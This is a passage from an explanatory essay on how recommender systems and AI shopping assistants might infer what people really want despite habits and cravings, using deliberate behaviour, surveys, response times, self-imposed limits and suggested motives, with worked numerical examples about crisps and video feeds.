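The comparison fails if something other than the bag triggers the habit. If the person reaches for a snack whenever a film starts, they will reach for the tin too, and the observer will count the habit as part of the value. The people who ate stale popcorn did so because they were in a cinema, so hiding the popcorn would not have removed the trigger. Someone who eats out of loneliness would also keep doing so after the snacks were moved to the tin.

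Sometimes the situation varies without anyone arranging it. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, according to research that Kleinberg and colleagues cite. A program trained to imitate their diagnoses could allow for tiredness if it knew how long each doctor had been working, because time on shift doesn't change what an X-ray shows. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, the designers of such programs typically don't collect this information.

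Online platforms can change the situation for millions of people at once. In their model of video watching, Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item that gives System 2 a chance to leave. When System 2 wants five items on average and moreishness is 0.5, the person would rather not be watching about one item in six. When moreishness is 0.8, this rises to four in nine. A break that always gave System 2 control just before a randomly chosen item would therefore make 17% of people leave in the first case and 44% in the second. Autoplay should have the opposite effect. If switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

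Kleinberg and colleagues accept that these conclusions depend on the designer's idea of what a break does, which can't be inferred from the data. For example, people might leave because the break annoyed them. But a similar correction has already worked for search engines. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when a lower one is better, partly because they stop reading early. Researchers measured this by tracking eye movements, and search engines improved their rankings by allowing for it, without needing to know anything else about the searcher's mind.

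### Behaviour that takes more thought

Another method compares a person's more automatic behaviour with their less automatic behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that clicking on an article may be more automatic than finishing it or commenting on it. If many people click on a certain kind of article but few finish it, the clicks are probably a poor guide to what readers want from it. Similarly, someone who finishes every open bag of crisps but never puts crisps on a shopping list may not want them much.

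Kleinberg and colleagues point out that behaviour less prone to bias is still somewhat biased, and that people do deliberate things less often, so a learner that uses only the most deliberate behaviour on record has less to learn from. To infer what someone would choose with full deliberation, the learner has to estimate how choices change as deliberation increases and extend that trend beyond anything it has observed.

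An invented example shows why extrapolating to fully deliberate behaviour is risky. Suppose psychologists rate behaviour from 0 (fully deliberate) to 1 (fully automatic), with reaching into an open bag at 0.8 and asking someone to pass the bag at 0.4. A learner infers from the reaching that eating is worth 0.8 more than not eating, and from the asking that it is worth 0.2 more. A straight line through these two points gives −0.4 at full deliberation, which would mean the person prefers not to eat. But the points also fit a curve that falls by three-quarters for every 0.4 on the scale, and this gives 0.05 at full deliberation, a very slight preference for eating. A third behaviour, scored 0.6, should give 0.5 on the line and 0.4 on the curve, but the learner would need well over 1,500 observations of it to tell these apart with any confidence.

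The shape of the curve has to come from a theory of automatic behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues complain that most psychological theories give only the direction of an effect, not its size, such as that automatic behaviour involves more stereotyping. They hope for something like the formulas for impatience, which economists could fit to data.

Comparing deliberate actions with automatic ones works even less well for cravings than for habits, because a person with an addiction may plan carefully to get something they wish they didn't want. The two kinds of action also differ in ways other than how much thought they take. For example, someone may think about what to write in a comment but be furious while writing it.

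Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, describe how a platform could combine many kinds of behaviour to estimate an item's value to the user. They treat this value as a hidden variable and ask the platform's designers to define it before estimating it. They applied the method to millions of people on Twitter and checked the results qualitatively, because there were no known true values to compare them with.

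### Small surveys and large records

A platform can also ask a few users what they think of their time on it, and use the answers to interpret everyone's behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a survey in which 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes have fewer misgivings. A pantry that orders food automatically could then use these answers when ordering for other people in each group. This assumes that people with similar recorded characteristics feel the same way about what they eat, and that the pattern doesn't change.

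In the model of video watching, surveys can also tell a long span from high moreishness, which session lengths can't. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the two kinds of content can differ in how utility changes with the length of a session. Here are the results when each item is worth 4 and the outside option is worth 1:

| Items watched in the session | Average utility, span 0.8 and moreishness 0.5 | Average utility, span 0.5 and moreishness 0.8 |
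|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 29.5 | −1.5 |

If users report that longer sessions are more worthwhile, the platform has little to worry about. If their satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is valuable but hard to stop watching. The platform can also ask people how much they meant to watch. If they meant to watch five items and watched nine, the extra four imply a moreishness of 0.8 in this model. But the platform should not simply minimise regret about watching too much, because people who never use it have nothing to regret.

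This assumes that the answers measure what System 2 got from the session, apart from random error. If the people whom the feed has kept scrolling longest are also the most reluctant to admit it, the error isn't random, and the platform will learn to make the same mistake for everybody.

### How long a choice takes

Two people who both choose crisps may take very different amounts of time to decide. Psychologists have found that people generally decide faster when one option is clearly better, whether they are comparing two numbers or two colours. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show that an observer can use this regularity to infer preferences without knowing anything about the random part of people's choices.

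Someone who eats crisps on 70% of evenings may still not like eating them on average. On 70 evenings out of 100 they might favour eating crisps by 1, and on the other 30 be against it by 4, which gives an average of −0.5. The noisy-choice formula excludes such a person because it assumes that random influences are as likely to favour one option as the other.

Response times can expose the error, because strong feelings lead to quick decisions. The test that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues derive is:

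share of refusals made by time t ≤ [P(eat) / P(not)] × share of decisions to eat made by time t

For the test to hold, the person must have decided to eat at least as often as they have refused by every time t. Suppose the person above takes two seconds to decide to eat and half a second to refuse. After one second there are 30 refusals and no decisions to eat, so the test fails and the observer should not infer a preference for crisps. If the refusals took three seconds, the test would hold, and the observer could infer that the person likes eating at least as much as not eating.

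If we also assume that random influences are symmetric, we can use response times to infer someone's preferences between options they were never offered together. Someone who slowly picks fruit over crisps and quickly picks fruit over celery probably prefers crisps to celery, because a slower choice suggests a weaker preference for fruit over the alternative.

Li, Zhang and colleagues put response times to use in machine learning in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024). They use a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up unevenly until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. The drift is the average speed at which the evidence builds up, and they take it to be the difference in value. If we score a choice of one option as 1 and the other as −1, this gives:

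difference in value / threshold = average choice / average decision time

Decision times help most when preferences are strong. With the threshold at 1, a person whose values for two options differ by 3 will choose the better one 99.8% of the time, and a person whose values differ by 6 will choose it almost every time. It would take thousands of choices to tell these two people apart, but the second decides in half the time, on average. Online shops face this problem because people skip nearly everything they are shown. How fast people skip an item may reveal how little they care for it.

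Li and colleagues fitted their model to data from people in three earlier experiments and simulated a learner that had to find each person's favourite option. The learner made fewer errors when it used decision times, but these times added little when preferences were weak. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) likewise reports that adding response times gave better results than choices alone when learning which images people prefer.

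The method can also show how strongly a crowd feels. Suppose the 70 and the 30 in the earlier example are people instead of evenings. Most of them favour crisps, but the average preference is against crisps because the minority feels more strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can be used to recover this average even when each person makes only one anonymous choice. This matters for language models because developers train them on pooled judgements from many people. The proof assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing. If the cautious people in a crowd mostly like one option and the hasty people mostly like the other, the estimate could be wrong because haste would look like strong feeling.

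Real response times have been less helpful in at least one test. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used judgements of language-model answers by 227 paid workers. Because some people are generally slower than others, they compared each worker's times only with that worker's other times, but the times were still not a useful sign of how strongly people preferred an answer. Agreement between workers was a useful sign, and using it improved accuracy on a separate test by three percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the times were misleading because the workers also had to explain and categorise their judgements.

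### Fast because of habit

None of these methods distinguishes between the three people on the sofa. If the pull of the bag affects how fast evidence builds up in the same way as value does, all three have the same drift rate and so the same response times.

A habit could make matters worse by giving eating a head start, so that the person reaches for the bag quickly and refuses only after a struggle. By any given moment, they would have chosen to eat more often than they had refused, and so they would pass the test that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues derived. An observer would then infer a preference for crisps from speed that came from habit. The mathematics is correct, but the habit violates the assumption that only a strong preference makes a choice fast.

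Some experiments show that habits appear in fast responses. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes one by Hardwick and colleagues, in which people learned to press one of four keys for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and another for about 40 trials. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. When people had to respond quickly, the group with more practice pressed the old key more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, practice made no difference.

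A fast response is not necessarily a habit. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports opposite patterns in two tasks. With more time to respond, habitual responses became rarer when people had to learn new keys, as Hardwick and colleagues found, but more common when people had to hold back a practised response because its reward had lost its value.

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, warn against inferring that a choice is intuitive because it is fast. In two sets of data, the apparent difference in speed between types of choice disappeared once they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option. So a fast reach for the crisps could come from a strong liking, a habit or both.

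Response times may reveal habits that choices alone would not show. According to *The evaluation of devaluation*, Luque and colleagues found that people who correctly changed their response after a reward lost its value took longer to respond than when the reward was still worth having. The delay grew with practice, but only when people were under time pressure. Someone who hesitates before turning down stale crisps may therefore have a habit of eating crisps. They may also have been tempted, so an observer would need to know how they respond to fresh ones.

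### Asking, and letting people set limits

The simplest way to get more evidence is to ask people questions. Their explanations of their choices are often incomplete, as with the stockings, though they can describe the weight they give to listed attributes fairly well. But an assistant that orders food can ask whether someone wants crisps in the house next week, and they can answer correctly even if they are quite wrong about why they eat them.

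It matters when a person is asked what they want. Before the choice, they can consider their plans without a bag in front of them, but they may misjudge how they will feel. Afterwards, they know how the evening went, but they may defend whatever they did, like the people who explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. If the two answers agree, they are better evidence together than either is alone. If they disagree, an observer needs other evidence to decide which to trust.

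Asking people what they want before a choice, or why they made it afterwards, does not reveal a motive they haven't noticed. Nadia would have asked for a quiet job before taking each post, and afterwards she would have said that nobody else was willing to lead.

People can also reveal what they want by restricting their own future choices. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine the owner of a smart pantry who can't resist Doritos but doesn't want to give them up entirely, and so keeps only a few small bags. The pantry detects how eagerly the owner eats them and gradually replaces them with large bags, treating the limit as unmet demand. If the owner had paid more per crisp for the small bags, that would have suggested they valued the limit, unless they bought small bags to keep the crisps fresh.

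A platform could learn in a similar way from the limits users set on their own use. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting how many users choose to add breaks to their feeds. If that number rises while the platform is making sessions longer, the extra viewing is probably unwanted.

An observer who treats a limit as evidence of a want must assume that the person expects to be tempted and that the plan deserves more weight than the temptation. The first assumption fails for people who don't notice the bag's effect on them, because they have no reason to hide the bag. Suppose 40% of reluctant eaters and 5% of enthusiasts would accept an offer to limit their crisps. Accepting would then multiply the odds that a person is reluctant by 8, but declining would reduce them by only about a third, so the absence of a limit is weak evidence that someone is happy with what they eat.

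### When an assistant suggests a motive

A conversation could reveal more than a question with a fixed answer. An AI assistant might notice that someone eats crisps mainly on evenings when they are alone, suggest that they are lonely, and ask whether that sounds right. The person might then recognise a motive they had never put into words.

Language models can already produce such suggestions. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to propose a few possible goals and beliefs, discards the unlikely ones and estimates the probability of the rest. If the answer is too uncertain, the system considers more mental states or looks further back in time. The system did better than earlier methods on several sets of test questions.

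The system assumes that people act rationally on their goals and beliefs, and it chooses between explanations with a score that rewards certainty and penalises complexity. Both the assumption and the score are drawbacks in the crisps example. An explanation that leaves out the pull of the bag is simpler and gives a more certain answer, so it would score well because of that omission. The tests also had known answers, and nobody asked the people concerned whether they had the suggested motives.

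Ludwig and colleagues propose in an October 2025 paper that algorithms should act as "thought partners" and help people towards reflective equilibrium. One of their examples is a confusing court summons form in New York City. Of the people who received a summons for a minor offence, 47% missed their court date, and a clearer form reduced missed appearances by 7 percentage points. Courts had assumed that people who stayed away wanted to. When Ludwig and colleagues gave the old form to a language model, it explained the form clearly in seconds. Such explanations help people understand their options, but the example doesn't test whether people can judge suggestions about their own motives. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly measured how often people accept a false motive suggested by an assistant.

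Older research gives some reason to worry that suggesting a motive to someone could change what they remember or want, since listing reasons for liking jams changed people's ratings of them. Someone who is told that they eat out of loneliness may start to remember their evenings that way. They may then phone a friend and eat less, which would seem to confirm the explanation even if the suggestion had created the wish for company.

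When people readily agree with suggestions about their motives, a rejection is much more informative than an acceptance. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that loneliness is the motive, and that people accept a true suggestion 90% of the time and a false but plausible one 60% of the time. If the assistant suggests loneliness and the person agrees, the probability rises only to 27%, whereas if they disagree, it falls to 6%.

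Researchers could measure this tendency to agree by suggesting some motives that the record gives no reason to suspect. They could also assign different suggestions to people at random. If people's later choices depended on which suggestion they had heard, the suggestion would have shaped the preference it was meant to reveal. A good test would also check a prediction that the person had not heard, such as that they eat less on evenings when someone happens to visit.

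An assistant can reduce the risk by letting the person speak first. In the savings scheme that Ludwig and colleagues admire, the consultant's software usually recommended the highest saving the rules allowed. He had noticed that employees who saw this figure tended to give up and do nothing, so he first asked each employee how much more they were willing to save. He then limited the recommendation to an increase of 5 percentage points unless they had offered more.

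### What a person has not disclosed

Better evidence about motives usually requires closer observation. To learn that someone eats crisps when lonely, an assistant has to record both what they eat and who is at home. The conclusion may be more sensitive than any fact that led to it. An insurer, an employer or another member of the household could be more interested in a list of evenings when someone felt lonely or struggled with an addiction than in a grocery list. The person also can't easily choose to keep a motive private if they haven't noticed it.

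The same conflict arises when a platform tries to correct an unwanted bias. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that Facebook could stop its feed from favouring the user's own group only if it knew the race or religion of the people who post. Users who welcome a fairer feed may still object to a company keeping that information.

Some methods need less information about individuals. Echenique and colleagues can estimate a crowd's average preference without knowing who made which choice, though they can't tell from this what any one person wants. Kaufmann and colleagues need to know which answers came from the same worker, but can discard that information after sorting the response times. A home assistant could keep a decision, such as "buy small bags", and delete the evidence behind it. It could often avoid inferring a motive by asking what the person wants to buy.

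### Restocking the crisps or asking first

Suppose the crisps have run out. An assistant can order a bag that will last ten evenings, or it can ask first. It is 60% confident that the person is the enthusiast, 30% that they are indifferent and 10% that they are reluctant. Whichever they are, they will eat crisps on seven of the ten evenings if the bag is on the table. If we count the value of eating but not the pull, the bag is worth about 6 to the enthusiast (7 × 0.85), nothing to the indifferent eater and −7 to the reluctant one.

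expected value of restocking = 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−7) = 2.9

expected value of asking = 0.6 × 6 − cost of asking = 3.6 − cost of asking

If the answer is accurate, as in the second line, the assistant buys crisps for the enthusiast and never for the reluctant eater. It should therefore ask the question if the combined harm from the interruption, embarrassment and loss of privacy is less than 0.7.

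Answers are not always accurate. Suppose one enthusiast in ten says no out of politeness, and one reluctant eater in five says yes because they happen to be craving crisps. Asking is then worth about 3.1 before counting the inconvenience. Its advantage over restocking falls from 0.7 to 0.2, so the assistant may do better to order the bag without asking. But if the same answer would hold for the next ten bags, the advantage of asking once rises to about 2, and asking is probably the better choice.

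The assistant's confidence matters just as much. If the assistant thought the person was 40% likely to be the enthusiast and 30% likely to be reluctant, restocking would be worth only 0.3, and an accurate answer would add 2.1. Keeping the crisps in a tin for a few weeks could move the assistant from one set of beliefs to the other.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a learner in this position should report something like a psychological uncertainty interval, a range of values that fit the behaviour under different accounts of what caused it. For milk the whole range is probably above zero, so the assistant can reorder it without asking. For the crisps the range runs from −1 to 0.85, so the right action depends on which account is true. The assistant might also buy a small bag while it waits for an answer, since that limits the loss if the person is reluctant.

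The calculation still depends on a judgement about which motives count. An assistant that treated the pull of the bag as part of what the person wants would value the bag at 6 for all three people and would have no reason to ask.
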